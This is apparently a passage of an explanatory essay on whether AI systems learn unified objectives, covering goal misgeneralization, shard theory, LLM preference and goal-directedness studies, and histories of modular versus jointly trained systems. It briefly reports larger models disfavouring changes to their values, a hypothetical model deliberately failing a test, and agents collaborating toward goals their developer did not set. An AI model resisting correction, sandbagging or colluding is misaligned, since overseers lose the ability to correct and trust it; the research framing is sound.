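The agent improved greatly when just 2% of its training levels had a randomly placed coin. In the red-door city, making 2% of the doors blue would lower the red-seeking robot's average from 10 points to 9.8. That difference is small, but it gives training something to correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But engineers can break a coincidence in the training data only if they notice it or happen to vary the right thing.

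Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's actor, which chooses the moves, separately from its critic, which estimates how many points will follow from each situation. Training uses those estimates to improve the actor. In a test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest at the end of the level.

The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped there, but this one walked through the wall all 114 times it got that far. Although both were trained on the same reward, the critic had learned the goal of reaching the wall and the actor had learned to keep moving right, and neither had learned to pursue the coin. The wall had been solid in training, so the two goals had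 always led to the same place.

In another game, agents were rewarded only for opening locked chests, which required keys. Agents trained where keys were scarce learned to collect them. When keys were plentiful, these agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. They had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, not just as a means of opening chests.

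None of this shows that the agents had learned to search. A network that had only learned to press "right" and jump over gaps would also run past the coin. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. To tell a wrong goal from incompetence, they compare how probable a path would be for an agent heading towards some goal and for a device following a fixed rule. On a small grid, this method gave a probability of 99.99% that an agent heading for the target's old position was goal-directed, and 7% for an agent that got stuck. In larger environments the calculation soon becomes impractical.

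### Many tendencies instead of one goal

"Move right" sounds more like a habit than a goal, and some researchers think most of what training produces is like that. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward mainly strengthens the computations that led to it. If someone rewards a robot for putting litter in a bin, the robot was probably processing information about litter and bins at the time, so those computations get stronger. Computations about the reward itself get stronger only if the robot already had them and they contributed to the action.

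Suppose someone gives the delivery robot a button that adds 10 points to its score. A robot whose only objective was points would stop delivering and press the button all day. Turner expects a robot trained on deliveries to keep delivering, because training has never strengthened a tendency to press buttons.

Turner argues that engineers who select models for high reward won't necessarily get models that pursue reward, because they select just as strongly for everything that goes with it. If the robot gets points only at doors and all the doors are red, selecting for points also selects for reaching doors and for reaching red things. Hubinger and colleagues would agree, but they and Turner disagree about whether training is likely to produce a single objective.

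Turner and Quintin Pope developed an alternative called shard theory. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, human values are influences that past rewards created and that particular contexts activate. Each of these influences on decisions is called a shard. If a friend's smile is rewarding, for example, the thoughts that led to visiting the friend become stronger and start to influence similar decisions. A 2023 interview with Pope on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, raises the possibility that superhuman AI will also turn out to be "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

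A delivery robot like this might have one tendency to put parcels down near doors and another to head for the charger when its battery is low. If the battery runs low in front of a customer's house, a robot with a single objective compares the 10 points for the parcel with what it would lose by running out of power. A robot made of shards follows whichever tendency is stronger at that moment, which may depend on whether it saw the door or the charger first.

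Shard theory may underestimate what connects these tendencies. Bose (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with research on human learning and objects that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. Training can also remove some conflicts. If the robot keeps turning back and forth between a door and a charger, it loses points, so further training on the total score should make it do this less. But this works only for conflicts that come up in training and affect the score.

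Turner's argument covers only methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, so it doesn't apply to systems such as MuZero, which search for high predicted rewards. It may also apply less well to language models. They are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they could already have reward-related computations that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner noted that he hadn't yet analysed the effect of this pre-training.

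### Do language models have consistent preferences?

If a language model contained only unrelated tendencies, its preferences should often contradict each other. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 18 open and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

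The researchers then looked for a utility function, a set of scores that explains the choices. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome an average score $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

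These scores fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models' choices also formed fewer cycles like the one in the three route planners' votes. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while for the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also found signs that the models' preferences are more than a ranking of options. When they described situations that lead to good or bad results with various probabilities, larger models increasingly valued each situation by its likely results. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. Simple classifiers could also predict the scores from the models' internal states. When asked free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose their highest-scoring option more than 60%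 of the time.

No developer would have asked for some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Larger models' choices were also less favorable to future changes in their values, though Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. As models grew, the preferences of different companies' models became more similar, which the researchers attribute to overlapping pre-training data. If they are right, much of what looks like a learned objective comes from text the models have in common, not from the goals each company trained for.

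This is good evidence that large models can rank outcomes consistently, but weaker evidence that they pursue those outcomes. In the main test, the model answers with a single letter, and its answer has no consequences. A model that had learned how a certain kind of character answers questions could answer consistently without using those answers to plan anything.

Combining the results from both orders of the options can also hide a kind of inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome half the time, so the method treats it as indifferent. GPT-4o may also deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly. Shard theory would predict that sort of dependence on context.

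### Do models use their full ability?

A model could rank outcomes perfectly and still make little effort to bring about the best one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured effort by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of ability} - \text{random score}}$$

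In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest tower it could. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model can measure well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16 cm, its goal-directedness is $(16-15)/(17-15) = 0.5$.

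To measure a model's abilities, the researchers first gave it each part of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights that well during the full task. A weak model can therefore get a perfect score for goal-directedness by doing as well as its abilities allow.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to build a tower than when it only had to measure the blocks. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more.

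Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked in much the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

Everitt and colleagues tested only goals given in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model could therefore score low because it has no strong goal or because a learned objective competes with the one in the prompt. The study also used only one artificial environment and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses.

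*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a test that is closer to the coin experiment. The agent still performed well when the researchers changed its environment in ways that kept the task equally hard, and it handled tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour, as the red postboxes would affect a robot that had learned to look for red. The researchers also used probes, small classifiers meant to detect goal-related information in a model's internal states. Behaviour alone is ambiguous because an agent that keeps failing may have the right goal but lack the ability to reach it.

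### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the errors themselves. They reasoned that a model pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a model without a stable goal should go wrong in different ways. For a numerical result, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

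Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how much results differ from their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose two robots each make two attempts to stop exactly at a customer's door. The table gives their stopping positions in metres from the door, with positive numbers to the right.

| | Stops at | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
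|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 and 4 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Robot B | −2 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

Both robots miss by 2 metres once and by 4 metres once, so their errors are equal in size. But robot A always stops to the right, as if it were aiming at the neighbour's door, while robot B stops on either side.

The researchers measured error-incoherence on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and on software repair. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split that works with probabilities. Across these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

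Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question. On the science questions and the software tasks, the longer attempts were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, and that trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. For example, if bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 1 to 0.5, total error drops from 10 to 1.5, but error-incoherence rises from 10% to 33%.

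In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps. However, the training data showed the correct next step every time, so the experiment lacked the ambiguity that makes a robot learn "red" instead of "door".

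"The Hot Mess of AI" predicts that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason it gives is that almost none of the ways a complicated system could behave involve optimizing a fixed objective. That is true, but training can get networks very close to doing correct arithmetic, which is also very rare among possible behaviors.

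Variance also builds up over a long task unless something, such as averaging, corrects it. If robot B planned its stop nine times and went to the average position, its variance would fall from 9 to 1 and its error from 10 to 2. Robot A's error would fall only to about 9.1. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini lowered variance but not bias. A robot can't use averaging to undo an irreversible action, but it can often plan several times before it acts.

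Bias can come from a flawed training score or from a model departing from what the score rewarded. Suppose a misplaced sensor made the training score highest for stopping 2 metres to the right of the door. Robot A stops 3 metres to the right on average, so 2 metres of its bias come from the flawed score and 1 metre comes from the robot's departure from what the score rewarded. Only that 1 metre could be due to a learned objective that differs from the training objective. Hägele and colleagues think the scores in their own tasks had no serious flaws, but they worry that where a training objective is badly specified, the bias it causes will come to dominate the error as models get better.

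High variance also doesn't rule out a consistent goal. For example, a model could deliberately fail a test by choosing at random among the three wrong answers to each question. If error is measured as the squared distance between probabilities, the model's bias² is about 1.33 and its variance about 0.67, so a third of its error counts as incoherent even though its aim never changes.

### Why the measurements point in different directions

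The three approaches to measuring a model's unity test different things, so a model could do well on one and badly on another.

| | What it measures | Main result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether stated preferences fit one set of scores | Larger models fit better | Whether the model acts on its preferences |
| Everitt and colleagues | How much of its ability a model uses for a given goal | Most models hold back on some tasks | Goals that don't come from the prompt |
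| Hägele and colleagues | How much of the error differs between attempts | The share rises with longer reasoning | Consistent goals that lead to varied errors |

A delivery robot could always say that it prefers an intact parcel to a late one and a late one to a crushed one. It could also read labels perfectly when that is its only job, but glance at each label only once during deliveries, and so take some parcels to the wrong address, a different one each time. Mazeika and colleagues' method would correctly rate this robot as very consistent, Everitt and colleagues' as not trying hard, and Hägele and colleagues' as making incoherent errors.

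The results are therefore compatible with a model that ranks outcomes fairly consistently but acts only loosely in line with that ranking. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may follow their rankings more closely. They also tested models one at a time, mostly on short tasks with a known answer, which would rarely give a model a chance to pursue a goal of its own. In a much less controlled setting, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many OpenAI agents had worked together towards something their developer had not specified.

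## Which design came first in fields that tried both

In speech recognition, translation and Go, modular systems worked first and jointly trained ones overtook them later. Driving fits this pattern less well, because an end-to-end network was steering a van in 1989 and companies still disagree about which design is better. Developers of language-model products have moved in the opposite direction, from a single model to several parts.

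### Speech recognition

Modular speech recognisers date from the 1970s. A typical one combined an acoustic model, which matched the recording to speech sounds, a pronunciation model, which matched sounds to words, and a language model, which estimated how likely people were to say those words. For a recording $X$, the recogniser chose the words $W$ with the highest value of

$$P(X \mid W)\,P(W).$$

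The acoustic and pronunciation models supply the first factor, and the language model supplies the second. Suppose a customer tells the delivery robot to go to "flat eight". "Flat ate" sounds the same, so the first factor is the same for both, but "flat eight" is a much more common phrase, so its second factor is higher.

Engineers traditionally trained the parts of a speech recognizer separately, each on a different objective, as Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015) point out in *Listen, Attend and Spell*. An acoustic model could therefore improve on its own test by learning to tell apart sounds that the language model would have told apart anyway.

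Chan and colleagues trained one network on 2,000 hours of Google voice searches to turn recordings directly into letters. Its "listener" summarized the sound, and its "speller" wrote the text one character at a time, drawing on the relevant moments of the recording. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The network's rate was 14.1%, or 10.3% when a separate language model re-ranked its best guesses. Google's best modular system had a rate of 8.0%.

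The order reversed two years later. In *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017) reported a word error rate of 5.6% for an improved version of the network, compared with 6.7% for Google's modular system. They said no network of this type had previously beaten a state-of-the-art modular recogniser on a large-vocabulary task. Yin, Prieto and colleagues (2018), at another company, soon reported a record 3.43% for a similar network on a standard public test of read English, in *Attention-based sequence-to-sequence model for speech recognition*.

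The experiments by Chiu and colleagues also give a good idea of what the jointly trained design had been missing. They started with a network much like the one from 2015 and added one improvement at a time:

| Change | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Starting network | 9.2% |
| Write fragments of words instead of letters | 9.0% |
| Attend to several parts of the recording at once | 8.0% |
| Keep the training machines in step | 7.7% |
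| Practise continuing from its own predictions | 7.1% |
| Discourage overconfident predictions | 6.7% |
| Train on the expected number of word errors | 5.8% |
| Re-rank the best guesses with a separate language model | 5.6% |

All these versions trained on 12,500 hours of speech, about six times as much as in 2015. The starting network was still far behind the modular system's 6.7%, so more data alone wasn't enough.

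The largest relative gain, about 13%, came from bringing the training objective closer to the measure that people cared about. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct transcript, but doesn't distinguish a transcript with one mistake from one with five. The new loss was

$$L = \sum_i \hat P(y_i)\,E(y_i) + \lambda L_{\text{ordinary}},$$

where $E(y_i)$ is the number of word errors in candidate transcript $y_i$ and $\hat P(y_i)$ is its share of the probability among the best candidates. If a correct transcript has 40% and one with two errors has 60%, the expected number of errors is 1.2. Swapping the percentages lowers it to 0.8. The researchers kept the ordinary loss as a second term because training was unstable without it.

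The best system also used a separate language model in its last step. This model was trained only on text and took up 80 GB, compared with 0.4 GB for the network. But the network reached 5.8% without the language model, while the modular system's 6.7% included a re-ranking step of its own.

### Translation

Researchers built the first statistical translation systems around 1990, and the phrase-based type that dominated the following decade appeared around 2003. One part of a phrase-based system supplied translations for short phrases, another scored their order, and a language model scored the fluency of the result. Engineers built these parts separately and then tuned their weights using a measure of translation quality, so even this modular design had a small amount of joint training.

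In 2014, researchers showed that a neural network could translate whole sentences almost as well as the best phrase-based systems. Two years later, Google replaced its phrase-based system for some languages. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the new system made about 60% fewer errors on several popular language pairs, based on side-by-side comparisons by people. Google was evaluating its own product, but the gap is large, and the system also matched or beat nearly all published results on a public test.

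Between 2014 and 2016, the neural design gained a mechanism called attention, which let it use every word of the original sentence instead of compressing a long sentence into one fixed list of numbers. Google also had to make a large network fast enough for a public service. It had far more text than academic researchers did, because its production datasets were several orders of magnitude larger than the public one.

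### Go

DeepMind tried both designs in Go within about two years. The first AlphaGo, which beat the professional player Fan Hui in October 2015 and the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had several networks that DeepMind trained in stages. One learned to predict human experts' moves, and a copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another learned to predict the winner from a given position. A hand-written search program combined them during a game.

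AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, had one network that output a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. It learned without any human games. If its search spent half its time on a move, training pushed the network's probability for that move towards 50%. Training also pushed the estimate of who would win towards the game's result. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

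This is the largest gap in these histories, but the score doesn't measure the effect of joint training alone, because DeepMind also changed the type of network and stopped using human games.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it learned chess, shogi and Go from only the rules. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) credits its use of a single network, rather than separate ones for moves and values, with making learning more efficient. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the strongest earlier chess and shogi programs relied on hand-written search and hand-written rules for judging positions. AlphaZero beat the best of them with one design for all three games. But a network trained on chess still couldn't play Go well, so each trained network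 served only its own game's objective.

AlphaGo Zero needed a method for learning from games against itself and enough computing power to play millions of them, but unlike the speech networks, it didn't need more human data. This was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and determine the winner with almost no computation. MuZero later learned the rules as well. In chess, modular design also became successful again. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, but in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for judging positions to its hand-written search, and it has won most of the main computer championships since.

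### Driving: an end-to-end system in 1989

An end-to-end network drove a vehicle long before modular cars could handle city traffic. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction the vehicle should travel. After training on simulated road images, the network followed real roads under certain conditions in a Carnegie Mellon University test vehicle. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that ALVINN could learn a new type of road from a human's driving in under five minutes.

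ALVINN came early because its task was narrow. It only had to keep a van on the road, and each moment of human driving gave it a correct answer to learn from. It didn't have to choose a route, give way at a junction or predict what a cyclist would do. Training a network for this task was easier than writing rules for every kind of road surface.

Modular cars were the first to manage something like city driving. In November 2007, the American defence research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge on a disused air base in California. Driverless cars had six hours to cover about 60 miles among other vehicles while obeying traffic rules. Six cars finished. The winner, Boss, also from Carnegie Mellon, had separate parts for perceiving its surroundings, choosing a route, deciding what to do at junctions and planning its exact path.

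Google began its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. It too relied on specialized models at first, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting when a light turned green. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

### UniAD keeps the modules and trains them together

The best-known attempt to combine the two designs is UniAD. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, objected that separately trained modules lose information and pass on errors. For example, if a perception module reports only "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", the planner can't take into account that the pedestrian is a child half hidden by a van.

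UniAD has separate modules for tracking other road users, mapping the road, predicting movements, predicting which areas will be occupied, and planning. The modules pass one another queries, learned lists of numbers that can carry more detail than a label and a position. Gradients from errors in the plan can flow back through these queries. The researchers first trained the tracking and mapping modules together, then all the modules together.

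However, UniAD trains on more than one objective. The perception and prediction modules also learn from their own correct answers, such as the marked positions of lanes. When the car plans, a hand-written optimization step moves the path away from areas that UniAD predicts will be occupied. Planning has priority mainly because the researchers chose and connected the other tasks to help it.

That priority has a small drawback. *DualAD* (2024) reports that perception gets slightly worse when it trains end to end as part of a system like UniAD. A team that tested perception alone would reject the change, even if the car drove better.

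It is hard to tell from the original results whether the car drives better. Hu and colleagues tested UniAD in open loop, which means they compared its plans with recordings of human drivers. The plans don't affect what happens next in such a test, so a small steering error can't grow. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had no demonstration in closed loop, where the car's actions affect the situations it faces next.

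Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found a serious problem with the test. They trained a small network whose only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, plus a command such as "turn left". The table compares its plans with those of UniAD and of a simple network that has cameras but no separate modules for perception or prediction.

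| | Average distance from the human's path | Collisions | Plans that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Cameras, no separate modules | 0.35 m | 0.34% | 3.16% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD without information on the car's own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

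UniAD avoided collisions no better than a network that received no camera images. This was possible because the car drives straight in 73.9% of the test data, so its current speed and direction usually predict where a human driver would go. When the researchers fed blank images to a similar system called VAD, its perception failed completely but its plans hardly changed.

Li and colleagues added kerbs to the test, and UniAD's plans hit them about half as often as those of the two simpler networks. This suggests that UniAD's modules contribute something, although the networks also differ in other ways.

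Later experiments have reached different conclusions about whether to keep such modules. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, which doesn't need UniAD's hand-labelled tasks. UAD ran 3.4 times as fast as UniAD, and its collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43%, compared with UniAD's 0.71%. These results are also open-loop, so the same doubts apply. The evidence for joint training is more consistent. *UniTeD* (2026) compares separate and joint training of perception and planning, and finds that joint training produces better plans.

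*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of UniAD, in which the original system had a driving score of 45.12. The researchers then replaced the way UniAD learns speed with an objective that scores possible speeds on several criteria. The driving score fell to 40.50 because the planner compresses all its information about the scene into a single query, which couldn't supply the evidence each criterion needs. The new objective improved on the original score only when the researchers also gave the planner a separate query for each criterion, which raised the score to 59.44.

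### What the car companies say

Companies reveal little about their designs, and their public claims also serve as advertising. Tesla claimed in the release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Drivers still had to supervise the software. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

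Waymo has moved in the same direction, but not as far. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose components pass learned lists of numbers to each other, so training can send the error back through all of them. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads. A separate validation layer in the car checks each path the model generates.

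Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses the old collection of specialized models as "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain. But it calls the separate validation layer "non-negotiable". Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its operating scale.

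This layer adds less safety if it tends to fail at the same time as the driving model. Waymo calls the layer independent, but wrote in 2025 that the same large model supplies information for its checks. If that model fails to detect a pedestrian, the layer may miss the pedestrian too.

Mobileye makes the strongest case for modules. In *Compound AI* (2025), the company says that it develops perception, planning and control independently, and that it writes basic safety rules into the system instead of training a network to learn them. Its researchers argued as early as 2016 that end-to-end training needs too many examples. In January 2026, Mobileye announced an additional, slower layer that reasons about the wider situation while the existing one makes urgent decisions (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*).

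In their investor presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz classify Waymo and Mobileye as compound AI systems and Tesla as end-to-end. This grouping obscures an important difference, since Waymo trains the main components of its driving model together, while Mobileye says it develops its layers separately.

Safety records can't yet settle the dispute. Waymo claims that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but this is the company's own figure and doesn't compare its design with another. Even independent crash rates for Waymo and Tesla wouldn't isolate the effect of training, because Waymo's cars have lidar (laser range finding), radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely on cameras. Axios also points out that Waymo would benefit if regulators adopted Waymo's recommended standards, because newer rivals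 have much less driving data.

### Language-model products add parts

Language-model products started as something close to a single part. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) describe the ChatGPT of November 2022 as one language model, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further for conversation. Starting in 2023, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to tools such as web search and a program that runs code.

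In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said it trained the router on signals such as when users switched models themselves.

A router can save money by sending simple requests to a fast model and difficult ones to a slow model. Suppose 80% of requests are simple, and the fast model costs 1 unit per request while the slow one costs 10. Sending everything to the slow model costs 10 units per request, while a perfect router lowers the average to 2.8. If the router also sends a quarter of the difficult requests to the fast model, the average drops to 2.35, but 5% of all requests get a worse answer. A company that trained the router mainly to save money would get that result, because the router's local reward would conflict with what users want from the whole product.

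A router can also fail separately from the models. The day after GPT-5's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had been broken for part of the previous day and that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

The agent products of 2026, such as Kimi K2.5, Codex and Claude Code, have many more parts. Besides sub-agents, they use search engines, compilers and other programs that nobody trained on the product's results. Adding such parts is often cheaper than training a model to do the same work. A search engine finds news from after the model's training, and engineers can replace the search engine without retraining the model.

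Developers first add a part to these products by hand, then look for a way to train it on something close to the final outcome, so they aren't simply returning to modular design. Moonshot trained Kimi's orchestrator on the results of the whole task, and OpenAI trained its router on signals from users. Waymo and Mobileye have taken the first step by adding slower reasoning systems to their cars.

### How much the order of arrival can tell us

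The table puts the cases side by side. "Modular" here includes systems whose parts share one purpose but train separately.

| Field | First working modular system | First working jointly trained system | Which overtook which | What the later design needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1970s | About 2015 | Joint, 2017: 5.6% word errors against 6.7% | Better training methods and more data |
| Translation | About 1990; phrase-based from about 2003 | 2014 | Joint, 2016: about 60% fewer errors | Attention, fast hardware, more text |
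| Go | AlphaGo, 2015 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Joint, 2017: 100 games to 0 | Millions of games of self-play |
| Following a road | – | ALVINN, 1989 | – | – |
| City driving | Urban Challenge, 2007 | Tesla's version 12, 2024, with supervision | Not settled | Much more driving data and larger networks |
| Language-model products | Tools from 2023, router in 2025 | ChatGPT, 2022 | Parts added; the gain varies by task | Models able to use tools reliably |

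In the first three rows, jointly trained systems arrived later and then won. This is weaker evidence of a general pattern than it looks, because people write histories of fields in which a new method succeeded. If researchers trained a single network for some task, got poor results and went back to separate parts, there may be no famous paper about it. Nobody knows how many such attempts are missing from the table.

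The tasks in those rows are also unusually easy to score. A program can count word errors or determine the winner of a game, and the score covers nearly everything the user wants. Driving is harder to score, since serious crashes are rare and a good trip also has to be comfortable and legal. It is also the field where neither design has clearly won. Many other tasks have no agreed score.

Computing power and datasets also grew throughout this period, so any method that needed a lot of both would have arrived late, whatever its objective. In speech and translation, engineers replaced many separate parts with one network at the same time as they reduced the number of training objectives, so the improvement could have come from either change. UniAD is closer to a fair test because it keeps its modules and trains them together, but its early results came from a benchmark on which a network without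 camera input did just as well.

Finally, these histories are almost entirely about training, which is only one of the ways a part can serve an objective. The acoustic model of a 1990s speech recogniser already served the final transcript by contribution, because the recogniser couldn't work without it. The later network's low error rate doesn't show that it represents "few word errors" anywhere inside it. For parts that serve by representation, the single goal arrived with the modular machine, since Deep Blue represented its objective in a hand-written scoring function in 1997, twenty years before AlphaZero learned one.

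## Whether general AI with one objective will come after modular AI

In speech recognition, translation and Go, jointly trained systems came after modular ones and outperformed them. But each of those systems had one job. A general AI would be able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and its development might not follow the same order. The question is whether engineers will build a general AI out of modules with their own jobs before they build one whose parts all serve a single objective.

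### What the claim means

If to "serve" an objective means to contribute to it, the claim is almost certainly false. Engineers who build a modular general AI for some overall purpose will keep the parts that help and remove those that don't. Every part would then contribute to that purpose, so the first modular general AI would also be a unified one.

If "serving" an objective means being trained on it, the claim is a real prediction. If the claim covers every part, though, it could come true in an uninteresting way, because a fully unified system might never exist. Nobody has a good reason to retrain a calculator on the results of the agent that uses it. A more useful version counts only the parts that make decisions, such as the models in an agent product and the orchestrator that assigns their work.

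If a part serves an objective by representing it, either kind of AI could come first. Engineers can put the same written objective into the prompt of every language model in a team without training any of them on it, so a team with one objective could come early. But each model also has to use that description when it chooses what to do, and Everitt and colleagues found that models often don't use their full ability when pursuing a goal given in their prompt.

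Most writers on this subject compare agents, which choose their own actions to reach a goal, with tools or services, which produce a result on request. This differs from the distinction between AI with one objective and modular AI. A translation network trained end to end on one objective is a tool, and an agent can consist of modules that were not trained together. The arguments about agents therefore apply only in part to the claim that general AI with one objective will come after modular AI.

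### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, gave a classic argument for expecting modular systems. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches with 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if someone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assembly jobs, and if someone interrupts him, he loses only the one he is working on.

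Hapgood's *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016) quotes the calculation that, with a 1% chance of interruption per part, Tempus has a $0.99^{1000}$ chance, or about 0.00004, of finishing a watch he has started. Hora has a $0.99^{10}$ chance, or about 0.90, of finishing a sub-assembly.

Simon concluded that Hora would work about 4,000 times as fast. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer systems course at MIT, explains that Simon multiplied the wrong quantities. If $p$ is the chance of interruption, a watchmaker needs $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average to add a part, and has to rebuild everything before it each time. The average number of steps for $k$ parts is therefore

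$$S_k = \frac{1 + S_{k-1}}{1-p}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad S_k = \frac{(1-p)^{-k} - 1}{p}.$$

At 1%, this makes Hora 1,973 times as fast. The same formula shows how much Hora's lead depends on the interruptions:

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus's steps divided by Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
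| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |

Without interruptions, Hora is slightly slower, because he has to join his sub-assemblies together.

Training a neural network is closer to the first row. Training adjusts all the parts at once rather than adding them one by one, and a half-trained network usually works to some extent. Engineers also save copies during training, so if a computer fails, they lose only the work since the last copy.

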